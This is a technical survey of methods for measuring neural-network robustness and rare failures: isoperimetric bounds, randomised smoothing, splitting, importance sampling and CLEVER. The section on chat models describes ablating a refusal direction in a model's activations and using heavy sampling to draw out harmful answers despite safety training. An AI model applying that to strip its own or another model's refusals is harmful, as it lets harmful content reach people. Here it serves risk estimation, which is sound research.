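The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the same expression as a bound, without assuming anything about the boundary's shape. If the model errs with probability μ under the noise, and μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). In the example with σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, at least half of the noisy copies therefore lie within about 0.23 of an error.

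To see why, we can enlarge the set of errors by adding every point within a distance t of it. A half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, gains the least probability from this of all sets with probability μ. Its probability grows to Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ), which reaches one half at t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so any other set with probability μ reaches one half at that distance or sooner.

Ford and colleagues compared their five networks with this limit by running 200 steps of PGD from each of 1,000 noisy copies per image. The median distances from noisy images to errors were close to the maximum the theorem allows for the networks' error rates. At σ = 0.6, a model would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ to raise this maximum distance to 5.

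The theorem concerns typical noisy copies of an image, not the clean image. At σ = 0.1, nearly all noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie in a thin shell about 5.5 from the clean image. The clean image is at the centre, where there are practically no noisy copies, and its nearest error may be much closer or much further than 0.23.

### Two boundaries that defeat the formula

Suppose first that a model is right everywhere within a distance of 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1 the noise has an average length of 5.54 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so about 1% of noisy copies fall beyond that distance. The formula gives a distance of 0.23, but the nearest error is 25 times as far away. The isoperimetric inequality still holds, because a typical noisy copy is only about 0.16 from an error.

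Similarly, Ford and colleagues found that the adversarially trained digit classifier from Mądry's team was 78.2% accurate under noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for a normally trained network, although it was much more robust to small changes in each pixel. It seems to have learned to convert pixels to black or white, which erases small changes but not large ones. Ranking the two networks by accuracy under noise would therefore put them in the wrong order for robustness to per-pixel attacks.

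Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, define a property much like that of the ball, in which noise below a certain length causes errors with probability zero. They report that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may have this property on a significant portion of images. An attacker could still find errors inside such a ball, because errors can exist even where their total probability is zero.

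The opposite failure occurs when a spike of errors reaches almost to the image. Suppose the errors fill a cone that starts 0.01 from the image and widens with distance. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular to the cone's axis. So even if the sides of the cone open to 80 degrees from its axis, which makes it almost a half-space, fewer than one noisy copy in 10²⁰ lands inside. If a separate flat boundary produces an error rate of 1%, the tester will report a distance of 0.23 and miss the error at 0.01.

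A two-dimensional slice through the cone would look nearly flat, so pictures of flat boundaries can be misleading. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, examined more dimensions at once. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they found the direction in which the boundary was closest, then the closest direction at right angles to it, and so on up to 50 directions. They also measured the distance to the boundary along random directions between these.

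As Paiton and colleagues added directions, the boundary stayed close and its distance grew slowly and smoothly. They conclude that adversarial examples are neither isolated points nor the result of sharp protrusions. That makes needle-like spikes unlikely on typical images. But 50 directions are few out of 3,072, and the search selected those in which the boundary was nearest, so an error region could be broad in all 50 and still be too narrow in the other directions for noise to hit.

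Their curvature measurements appear to conflict with those of Ford and colleagues. Normally trained networks had more curved boundaries than adversarially trained ones, yet followed the flat-boundary formula more closely. This may be because the difference in curvature was largest in the directions an attack finds and much smaller in random directions, which are the ones that matter for noise.

### Error curves over many noise levels

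Measuring the error rate at several noise levels can distinguish a flat boundary from a ball, which a single measurement cannot do. If the boundary is flat, d fixes the whole curve μ = Φ(−d/σ). An image with an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 should then have a rate of 12% at σ = 0.2 and about two in a million at σ = 0.05. With the ball, errors would be almost absent at σ = 0.09 and almost certain at σ = 0.11. If the values of d calculated at different noise levels disagree, the boundary isn't flat. This check cannot detect a spike, because noisy samples miss it at every noise level.

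In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) plot "robustness curves" for whole data sets. They add noise of level σ, scaled to the spread of each input feature. At each level, they use repeated sampling to estimate a bound that the network's mean squared error stays below with 95% probability. The curve shows how this bound, divided by the error on clean inputs, changes as σ rises. For a digit classifier, the bound reached twice the clean error at σ = 0.15 when noise affected every pixel, and at σ = 0.46 when each pixel had a one-in-four chance of being changed.

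The curves on all five data sets closely fit a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve common in models of growth. It rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off once noise overwhelms the input. The function describes compactly how a model degrades, and the method needs no access to the model's parameters. However, the bound applies to an average over the data set, so it does not give the distance to the nearest error for any one input.

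Comparing the fitted curves also requires care, because Levene and Harris rank them by shape after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1. Their ranking puts a model of cancer mortality first, although its error doubled at σ = 0.05, sooner than any other model's. The heart disease model's error had not quite doubled at σ = 1, yet it ranks fourth out of five.

### Randomised smoothing

Almost the same formula can give a guarantee, provided that it is applied to a different classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier out of the original model. It makes many noisy copies of an input, runs the model on each, and returns the most common answer. If the model gives that answer on a share p of noisy copies, with p above one half, the result of the vote stays the same for every change to the input shorter than:

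R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With p = 1 − μ, this is the same number as −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

In the proof, an attacker moves the input by a distance r, and all the noisy copies move with it. The vote can change only if the leading answer's share falls to one half. Of all models that start with a share p, the one whose share falls fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. Its share becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The guarantee therefore holds for a boundary of any shape, since a flat one is the worst case, whereas the estimator relies on the boundary being flat.

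The ball and the spike show how much the voting classifier can differ from the original model. In both cases μ is 1% at σ = 0.1, so the vote is safe up to a distance of 0.23. With the spike, an attacker can fool the original model at a distance of 0.01, but the spike has no influence on the vote because hardly any noisy copies land in it. With the ball, the original model is safe up to 5.71, but the vote changes at about 1.4, where half of the noisy copies fall outside the ball. The two classifiers always agree only when the model is linear.

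Smoothing is therefore a defence, and its certificate does not estimate the undefended model's robustness. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026), which adapts the method to models with random outputs, lists among its limitations that smoothing is unsuitable where the output has to match the original model's, as in physics simulations. Smoothing works best when the original model has been trained on noisy images. With such training, Cohen and colleagues obtained an ImageNet classifier that was correct, with a certified radius of at least 0.5, on 49% of test images.

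The formula also requires the tester to count every noisy copy. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) analyses systems that discard some copies, such as those on which the model is unsure, and vote among the rest. If a system discards nine copies in ten and 90% of the remainder agree, the leading answer has only 9% of all copies. In one of the paper's examples, applying the formula to the share among the remaining copies gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at a distance of 0.10.

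Li and colleagues show that adding a second set of samples from a different noise distribution can improve the certificate. The standard radius depends only on σ and the vote shares, so it does not grow with the number of pixels unless the tester can use stronger noise. For models with their ball-like property, they prove that the second set certifies a radius of at least 0.02σ√n when n is large enough. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that would be 7.8σ.

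Certifying such a radius with the standard formula would take too many samples. Even if every noisy copy gives the same answer, the tester can only conclude that errors are rare, and Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 copies. Using that many took them 110 seconds per ImageNet image. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a competing method without random sampling, states that smoothing still takes thousands to tens of thousands of model runs per image.

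The estimator for undefended models has the same limit. If 1,000 noisy copies produce no errors, μ could still be as high as 0.3%, so even if the boundary is flat, the tester can only say that the nearest error is probably more than 2.7σ away.

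## Estimating failures too rare for plain sampling

If a tester draws n random perturbations and none causes an error, the failure probability p could still be as high as about 3/n. The chance of n draws without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on p. Showing at this confidence level that p is below one in a million takes about three million draws without a failure.

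Measuring p takes many more draws than bounding it. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the relative error of a single draw (its standard deviation divided by its mean) as √((1 − p)/p). Averaging n draws divides this by √n, so a relative error of 10% takes about 100/p draws when p is small. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this is 10¹¹ draws for a failure that happens one time in a billion. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018), five million draws took about an hour on an image classifier with two million parameters. At that speed, 10¹¹ draws would take more than two years for a single image.

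Measuring the error rate under stronger noise and converting it into a distance to the boundary avoids the need for so many samples, but this works only if the boundary is flat. Other sampling methods estimate the small failure probability directly.

### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues break a rare failure into a series of steps that are each fairly common. This requires a score that shows how close the model is to failing. For a classifier, they take the highest output of any wrong class and subtract the output of the correct class. The score s is negative while the model is right and reaches zero when it errs. With thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < 0, the failure probability is a product of conditional probabilities:

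P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the last threshold before 0)

The tester starts with, say, 10,000 random perturbations and computes the score of each. The tester sets the first threshold at the score that the top tenth reach, so the first factor is 0.1. The tester then discards the other 9,000 and copies the remaining 1,000 at random until there are 10,000 again.

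Most of these perturbations are duplicates, so a Markov chain (a random process in which each step depends only on the current position) moves them apart by proposing a small random step from each copy. If the distribution is uniform, the chain accepts the step whenever the new perturbation is still allowed and still scores above the threshold. If it rejects the step, the copy stays where it is. After perhaps 1,000 proposals per copy, the copies are close to a fresh random sample of the perturbations above the threshold. The top tenth set the next threshold, and the process repeats until the threshold reaches zero.

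Suppose the correct class usually leads by about 12 points, and the thresholds are −9, −7.5, −6, −4.7, −3.4, −2.2, −1 and 0. Each of the eight steps keeps a tenth of the perturbations, so the failure probability is 0.1⁸, or 10⁻⁸. With 10,000 perturbations at each step, each factor has a relative error of 3%. If the errors are independent, the product has a relative error of 3% × √8, or about 8.5%.

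The seven rounds of moves take 70 million model evaluations, while plain sampling would need about 14 billion for the same accuracy. If the failure is ten times rarer, splitting needs one more threshold and 10 million more evaluations, while plain sampling needs ten times as many evaluations as before. With these settings, splitting takes fewer evaluations than plain sampling only when p falls below a value somewhere between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶.

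### Checks against known answers

Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. It came with 500 properties, each a requirement on its output over some range of inputs. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of these properties can be violated and the other 328 cannot. Splitting found a violation for each of the 172 and returned zero for the rest. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed eight of the rarest violations and took about three minutes per property, while splitting took about three seconds. Splitting's estimates closely matched those from plain sampling wherever plain sampling was reliable, and they hardly varied over 30 runs.

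Keeping a quarter or a half of the perturbations at each step, instead of a tenth, biased the estimates for rarer failures unless the chain made more moves. Inputs with more dimensions also needed more moves. For small networks, 1,000 moves per step gave high accuracy on handwritten digits, but CIFAR-10 images needed up to 2,000. On the classifier with two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, and its estimates agreed with those from the hour-long plain sampling.

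These comparisons cover only probabilities that plain sampling can estimate, about one in a million or higher with five million draws. For lower probabilities, the evidence on image classifiers is that repeated runs agree and that the estimates stabilize as the number of moves grows. Both would also happen if every run missed the same narrow region of errors.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) extended splitting to small language models. They estimated the probability that a random prompt makes a particular token the model's top choice, for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. A prompt can't change by a tiny step, so their Markov chain moves the model's internal activations. This biases the estimates, because the chain needs a formula for the distribution of activations and the fitted formula is only approximate.

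The method still had lower bias than the strongest competing method on the one-layer and four-layer models. The competing method tends to overestimate, so it scored better when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily. Older methods that search over prompts often found no prompt that produced the rarest tokens, so they returned an estimate of zero.

### What an estimate of zero means

When no allowed perturbation causes an error, the thresholds rise without ever reaching zero, so the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues stop it once the running estimate falls below a chosen limit and report zero. A reported zero therefore means that the failure probability is probably below the limit, but it doesn't prove that errors are impossible. A positive estimate is firmer evidence because it comes with perturbations that make the model err.

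In one experiment the limit was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, but an attacker who can compute gradients can find failures even rarer than that. Suppose a linear classifier gives equal weight to all 784 pixels of a digit image, and an attacker has to change every pixel by half the allowed amount to cause an error. The probability that uniform noise moves the output as far is well below e⁻²⁵⁰, so splitting would report zero even though a single step of FGSM causes an error. In the experiment itself, a digit classifier counted as mostly robust at ε = 0.1 before any training for robustness. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest error may matter more when there is a capable adversary.

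Splitting can also estimate the failure probability accurately but miss the errors an attacker would use. The previous section gave an example with a thin cone of errors close to an image and a flat boundary further away. In that example, splitting would reach the errors beyond the flat boundary after two thresholds and stop with a correct estimate of 1%, almost certainly without entering the cone.

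### Choosing the perturbation distribution

Testers often have little basis for choosing the distribution of perturbations. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a conservative estimate, defined as the lowest share of correct answers under any distribution in a stated set.

This value lies between worst-case robust accuracy and the share under any particular distribution in the set. If the set includes distributions that always produce the same perturbation, the value equals worst-case robust accuracy, because the worst such distribution produces an adversarial example every time if one exists. The estimate's conservatism depends on which distributions the set excludes.

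Wang and colleagues restrict the set to mixtures of a few Gaussian distributions. They generate the perturbations at low resolution, enlarge them to image size and keep every pixel change within the allowed bound. A small network learns the mixture that most reduces the lead of the correct class. They then estimate the share of correct answers by plain sampling from the learned mixture. The table gives results for normally trained CIFAR-10 networks with a bound of 16/255, as percentages of the images that each network classified correctly without perturbation. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

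| Network | Gaussian | Uniform | Laplace | Learned mixture | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.28 | 97.21 | 95.13 | 76.29 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.42 | 94.94 | 92.23 | 86.84 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16 | 89.08 | 93.36 | 88.76 | 74.53 | 0.00 |
| WideResNet-50 | 94.20 | 96.25 | 94.02 | 81.32 | 0.01 |

The three fixed distributions rank the networks identically, with ResNet-18 first. With the learned mixture, ResNet-18 drops to third and ResNet-50 leads by more than five points. Much of that lead comes from the estimator, because each mixture in the table depends on image features from the network under test, and ResNet-50's features happen to produce weak perturbations. When the team used ResNet-50's features for all four networks, the scores lay between 86.03% and 86.81%. ResNet-50 came first and VGG-16 last whichever network supplied the features, but the order of the other two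 changed.

The learned mixtures are also less conservative than they should be. Letting the perturbation distribution depend on the image can only lower the true minimum, yet for ResNet-18 the image-dependent version gave 84.17%, higher than the 73.25% from the version that ignored the image. Training evidently stopped well short of the worst distribution available, so such a figure is best treated as an upper limit on the true minimum.

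### Rotations, blur and other structured changes

Tilting a camera or blurring its lens changes many pixels at once by large amounts. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (*PRoA*, 2022) estimate how likely such changes are to cause a failure by drawing their parameters at random, for example a rotation angle between −35 and 35 degrees. They certify an image if they are highly confident that fewer than 5% of the changes cause a failure. The test is slightly too strict, because it counts any large enough shift in the model's output probabilities as a failure, even if the label stays the same.

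The tester keeps sampling until the confidence interval lies entirely above or below 5%. Repeated checking gives the tester many chances to stop on a lucky result, which would make an ordinary interval invalid. The method therefore uses a wider interval that is valid at every stopping point. By its formula, certifying an image at 99.99% confidence takes about 3,800 draws even if none fails, compared with about 180 for a test with a fixed number of draws.

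The models' ranking again depends on the perturbation. At 99.99% confidence, a normally trained ResNet-18 was certified for rotation on 32.0% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 15.4% for an adversarially trained version. For blur, the normally trained model was certified on 3.4% of images and the adversarially trained one on 18.8%.

Rotation has only one parameter, so a tester can also try closely spaced angles and find the worst one. At the worst angle for each image, the normally trained network classified 26.9% of images correctly, not far below the 32.0% certified. The gap was wider for image scaling, with 45.4% correct at the worst setting and 67.1% certified. Both gaps are small compared with those for pixel noise.

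### Rare responses to a single query

A chat model samples its responses, so even a fixed query has a failure probability, the chance that a single response is harmful. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five chat models 313 harmful requests without adding any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it instead sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

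All five models had safety training. A model without it would probably comply often enough for plain sampling to be enough, so for undefended models the method is more useful for estimating rare behaviour other than compliance.

Splitting is awkward here because the judge needs a complete response, and half a response has no obvious score. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They draw responses from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then give each response a weight that corrects for the alteration:

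estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here x₁ to x_k are the sampled responses, and h is 1 if the judge labels a response harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model produces a response with probability p(x), and the altered model with probability q(x). Each is the product of the model's next-token probabilities, so the tester can calculate both exactly. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful response that the original can.

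Suppose that 250 of 500 responses from the altered model are harmful and that the weights of those 250 average 0.0002. The estimate is then 250 × 0.0002/500, or one in 10,000. Plain sampling with 500 draws would find no harmful responses 95% of the time.

Angell and colleagues build the altered model by comparing the original's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusing, which they partly remove while the model writes. Harmful responses stay rare if they remove too little, but if they remove too much, the model writes text that the original would hardly ever produce, and the importance weights become erratic. They can also blend the altered model's next-token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They choose these settings on a tenth of the queries, then use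 them for all queries. The method requires access to the model's internals, which an outside tester of a commercial model usually lacks.

The estimates matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. For example, 500 responses were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. But the reference values came from 10,000 plain draws, which contain only one harmful response on average when the probability is 10⁻⁴. Even when the probability is 0.1%, the reference has a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The agreement is good evidence that the estimates are accurate for probabilities of about 1%, but weak evidence for those near 10⁻⁴. Some of the estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to check by plain sampling.

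Each estimate also applies to one exact wording of one query, and extending it to queries that nobody has tested takes further assumptions.

### When the altered model misses some failures

Importance sampling can give badly wrong estimates if the altered model rarely produces some of the original's failures. Bai and colleagues describe this problem when errors fall in two separate regions and the tester's sampling is centred on one of them. Suppose a chat model can give two kinds of harmful answer to a request, each with probability 0.00005. The altered model gives the first kind with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.000001.

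Nearly every run of 500 responses will contain only the first kind and give an estimate of 0.00005, half the true value. About one run in 2,000 will include a response of the second kind, whose weight of 50 raises the estimate to about 0.1, a thousand times the true value. The method is still right on average, but a tester who does one run will probably get a figure that is too low and see no sign of it in the data. Yang and colleagues warn that the usual check, which measures how unequal the observed weights are, can show no problem in this case.

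*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids using an altered model by applying the idea of splitting to unfinished responses. The original model writes many responses in parallel and pauses at set points. The algorithm groups the unfinished responses, at first by the model's internal activations and later by a harm score. It then copies responses in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total weight. Poor grouping makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

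They compared this with the method of Angell and colleagues on a small story-writing model that produced toxic text with probability 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the standard deviation was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ for their own estimates and 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for those from Angell and colleagues' altered model, compared with an expected 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ for plain sampling. The 10- to 20-fold saving evidently does not carry over to every model and task, since even the better method saved only about half of the samples here.

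A second comparison used Llama 3.1 8B and requests about illegal goods, with 1,024 samples per run. The reference probability was 0.25%. Estimates averaged 0.57% with the altered model and 0.31% with the new method. However, only 0.39% of the altered model's responses were harmful. The alteration had barely worked, so the comparison probably understates what the older method can do.

The new method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues reused the old samples from another story prompt after lowering the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference probability to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The new method's best estimate was within about 1% of that reference. The altered model's estimate was 58% too low because its samples were concentrated on text that met the old definition.

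Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events by choosing ones with known probabilities, such as the appearance of a particular token in a response. For such an event, the tester can sample ordinary responses and add up the token's probability at each step until it first appears, so every response contributes to the reference value, even if the token never appears. Their estimator retrains the model to produce the token more often, penalizes it for moving far from the original, and then weights the samples as in other importance sampling.

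For probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the retraining. On GPT-2, an early language model with no safety training, estimates from 128 responses each fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value in 95% of runs, averaged over events rarer than 10⁻⁷. The retraining relied on the token's own probability, which closely tracked the event, but there is no equally direct signal for a harmful answer.

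## Predicting the worst case from the largest values in a sample

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample, works with ordinary samples, whereas splitting and importance sampling steer the sampler towards failures. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-500-years flood from 50 years of records. A tester can do the same with a model by recording some measure of vulnerability for each sample and extrapolating from the highest values to higher ones that were not observed.

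### Three possible shapes for a maximum

Under mild conditions, the average of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed, whatever distribution the draws come from. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is the counterpart for the largest draw. The theorem applies when the maximum of n independent draws from one distribution, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution as n grows. Unless this limiting distribution is a single point, it must belong to one of three families.

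| Family | Upper tail of the individual draws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse Weibull | Stops at a finite value | Uniform distribution |
| Gumbel | Thins out roughly exponentially or faster | Normal distribution |
| Fréchet | Thins out slowly, as a power law | Sizes of cities |

The spacing of the largest values in a sample helps the tester estimate how far the distribution extends above them. If the highest of 100 draws from a uniform distribution are 4.95, 4.90 and 4.85, the distribution probably ends near 5.00. The same values would lead to a different estimate if the distribution had a different tail, so the tester has to know or assume which family of distributions the sample came from.

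The theorem doesn't specify how large n has to be, and it doesn't apply to every distribution. For example, the highest of many dice rolls is almost always a six, so there is no curve to fit.

### How CLEVER works

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses extreme value theory to estimate how much an attacker has to change an image to cause an error. The resulting score is called CLEVER, for "Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness".

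A classifier computes a number for each class and picks the class with the highest. The margin g(x) is the number for the predicted class minus the number for a rival class, and the model switches to the rival when g falls to zero. If the margin can't change by more than L per unit of distance anywhere near the image x₀, then for every change δ in that area:

g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − L·‖δ‖

The margin therefore stays positive for every change smaller than g(x₀)/L, where L, the local Lipschitz constant, is the largest gradient norm of g within the area. This norm is the gradient's Euclidean length if changes are measured by Euclidean distance, or the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries if the limit applies to each pixel.

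Finding the true maximum would require an exhaustive search, so Weng and colleagues estimate it:

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from a ball of radius R around the image, and compute the gradient norm at each.
2. Keep only the largest of the 1,024 values.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Its cumulative distribution function is exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for values y below the endpoint a, and the fitted endpoint is the estimate of L.
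5. Divide the margin by L, and cap the result at R.

With a margin of 2 and L = 5, the score is 2/5 = 0.4. Weng and colleagues used R = 5, so the cap has no effect here. If R were 0.3, the score would be capped at 0.3. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents its own version of CLEVER, explains that the estimate of L might not apply outside the ball. For an attacker who accepts any wrong class, the tester repeats the procedure for every rival class and takes the lowest score.

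The fitted endpoint can't be lower than the largest observed maximum. If the steepest gradient in the sample were 4.6, using it directly would give a distance of 0.43, and extrapolating to 5 would lower it to 0.4.

### Does the fit justify the extrapolation?

Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because the gradient norm has an upper limit. But their appendix shows that in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, the gradient is constant within each of a finite number of regions. The gradient norm can therefore take only finitely many values. With enough samples, the maximum would settle on the highest of these values, as with the dice, so the reverse Weibull curve can only be an approximation for samples too small to include a point from the steepest region.

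For at least 93% of images on each network tested, a goodness-of-fit test did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution. This is weak support for the estimate of L, because the test compares the fitted distribution with the observed maxima, and the distribution's endpoint lies beyond them.

Like Gaussian noise, CLEVER's samples are almost never close to the image. With R = 5, 99% of them are more than 4.99 from a CIFAR-10 image, while attacks on these networks find errors at around 0.2. CLEVER therefore assumes that gradients far from the image indicate the steepest gradient anywhere in the ball. If a small area near the image is much steeper, the samples will miss it and the score will be too high, even though the curve will still fit and repeated runs will still agree.

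### Comparison with attacks

Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the distances at which attacks found errors. The main attack, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that produces an error. The table gives average Euclidean distances for three undefended ImageNet classifiers, with 100 images each and a randomly chosen target class.

| Network | Distance found by attack | CLEVER score | Images with a score above the attack's distance |
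|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |

If a score is larger than the distance at which an attack caused an error, the score is wrong, because it implies that there are no errors within that distance. A smaller score could still be wrong, since a better attack might find a closer error.

The average scores can also be wrong. On a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the attack reached the second most likely class at an average distance of 0.262, but the average CLEVER score was 0.599. When distance was measured by the largest change to any pixel, the average score exceeded the attack's distance only for this network and target, at 0.014 against 0.013 for an iterated version of FGSM. On the ImageNet networks with random targets, the scores were five or six times smaller than the changes that iterated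 FGSM found. Weng and colleagues suggest that a large gap may indicate that a stronger attack exists, though it could equally mean that the score is too pessimistic.

For choosing between undefended models, the order matters more than the distances. CLEVER ranks the three ImageNet networks in the opposite order from the attack, but this may be chance, since the attack's distances differ by less than 10%. A reversal on handwritten digits is harder to attribute to chance. When any wrong class counted as an error, the attack needed a larger average distance for a seven-layer convolutional network (1.500) than for a network with one hidden layer (1.113), but the convolutional network had the lower CLEVER score (0.721 versus 0.819). On CIFAR-10, CLEVER and the attack ranked the same two designs in the same order.

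The method is practical for large networks, but slow. One batch took between 2.9 seconds (MobileNet) and 8.9 seconds (Inception-v3) on a consumer graphics card of the time. At that speed, 500 batches on Inception-v3 would take over an hour for one image and one target class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave almost the same score as 500.

### Comparison with exact values

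Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, used integer programming to compute L exactly for small ReLU networks, with 20 or 30 units in each hidden layer, and checked CLEVER's estimates against the exact values. On the task of telling handwritten ones from sevens, CLEVER's estimate of L was 37% too low. The largest gradient in a plain random sample was 42% too low, so CLEVER's extra sampling and curve fitting reduced the error only slightly. On synthetic data, CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high, and the plain maximum was 33% too low.

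If the true L is 5 and the margin is 2, the distance is 0.4. Estimating L 37% too low gives a distance of 0.63, and estimating it 28% too high gives 0.31.

For networks this small, there are better options than CLEVER. On the digit networks, the exact calculation took 69 seconds on average and CLEVER took 21. A simplified version of the integer program gave a guaranteed upper limit on L in a quarter of a second. That limit was only 39% too high, but on the synthetic data it was 362% too high. The exact method takes exponential time in the worst case, so it can't replace CLEVER on an ImageNet network.

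These results also make the comparison with attacks harder to interpret. Underestimating L makes the score too high, but the formula g(x₀)/L lowers it, because it treats the margin as falling all the way to the boundary at the steepest rate found anywhere in the ball. These two errors partly cancel, so a score can be below the attack's distance even when L is underestimated.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, tried to make the formula less pessimistic. They use the gradient norm s at the image itself and estimate the largest curvature k in the ball, again from sampled maxima. The distance is then:

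(√(s² + 2k·g(x₀)) − s)/k

With a margin of 2, a gradient of 3 at the image and a curvature of 4, this gives (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5. The gradient reaches 5 only at the end of that distance, whereas the original formula uses 5 throughout and gives 0.4. In practice the change helped little. On a CIFAR-10 network, the new score was higher on 82% of images when the target was the second most likely class, but on only 24% when the target was random. The average scores from both formulas were about four to seven times smaller than the distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack.

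### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that gradient masking can mislead CLEVER, just as it can mislead the attacks CLEVER was meant to improve on, because both depend on gradients.

In his example, an ordinary undefended network g receives its input through a staircase function h, so that the full model is g(h(x)), with:

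h(x) = ceil(c·x)/c

Here ceil rounds up to the next whole number. With c = 255, h rounds each pixel to one of the usual 8-bit brightness levels. This hardly changes the network's predictions, so adversarial examples still exist at almost the same distances. But h is a staircase function, flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at practically every point that CLEVER samples. The estimate of L is then zero, the division gives an infinite distance, and CLEVER returns its maximum score, R.

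CLEVER applies only to functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a function with jumps does not have, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. The function then has a finite Lipschitz constant, and narrowing the ramps can make the chance that any sample lands on one as small as desired. But with 3,072 pixel values and 512,000 samples, the ramps could take up only about one part in 30 billion of each step for CLEVER to have a 95% chance of missing them all.

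Goodfellow's more practical concern is numerical error. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so every function they compute is either constant or changes in jumps. A sigmoid unit, whose output levels off at 0 and 1, can be so close to its limit that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. CLEVER can't detect this, so a tester can't tell whether a high score means that the model is robust or that the gradients have vanished. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the objection, describing it as a soundness problem.

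In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng and colleagues replied that they intend the score for designers who know how their network processes its input. These designers can run the staircase as usual but ignore it when computing gradients, since its output is nearly equal to its input. They add that CLEVER uses the network's outputs before the final step that turns them into probabilities, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients. They also argue that if masking affects only the area close to the image, CLEVER samples widely enough that it is likely to reach points outside that area.

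The correction was tested on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two steps that mask gradients: reducing colour depth from eight bits to three, and JPEG compression. For random target classes, the average score was 0.356 without either step, 0.262 with reduced colour depth and 0.278 with compression, so masking gradients did not make the network appear more robust.

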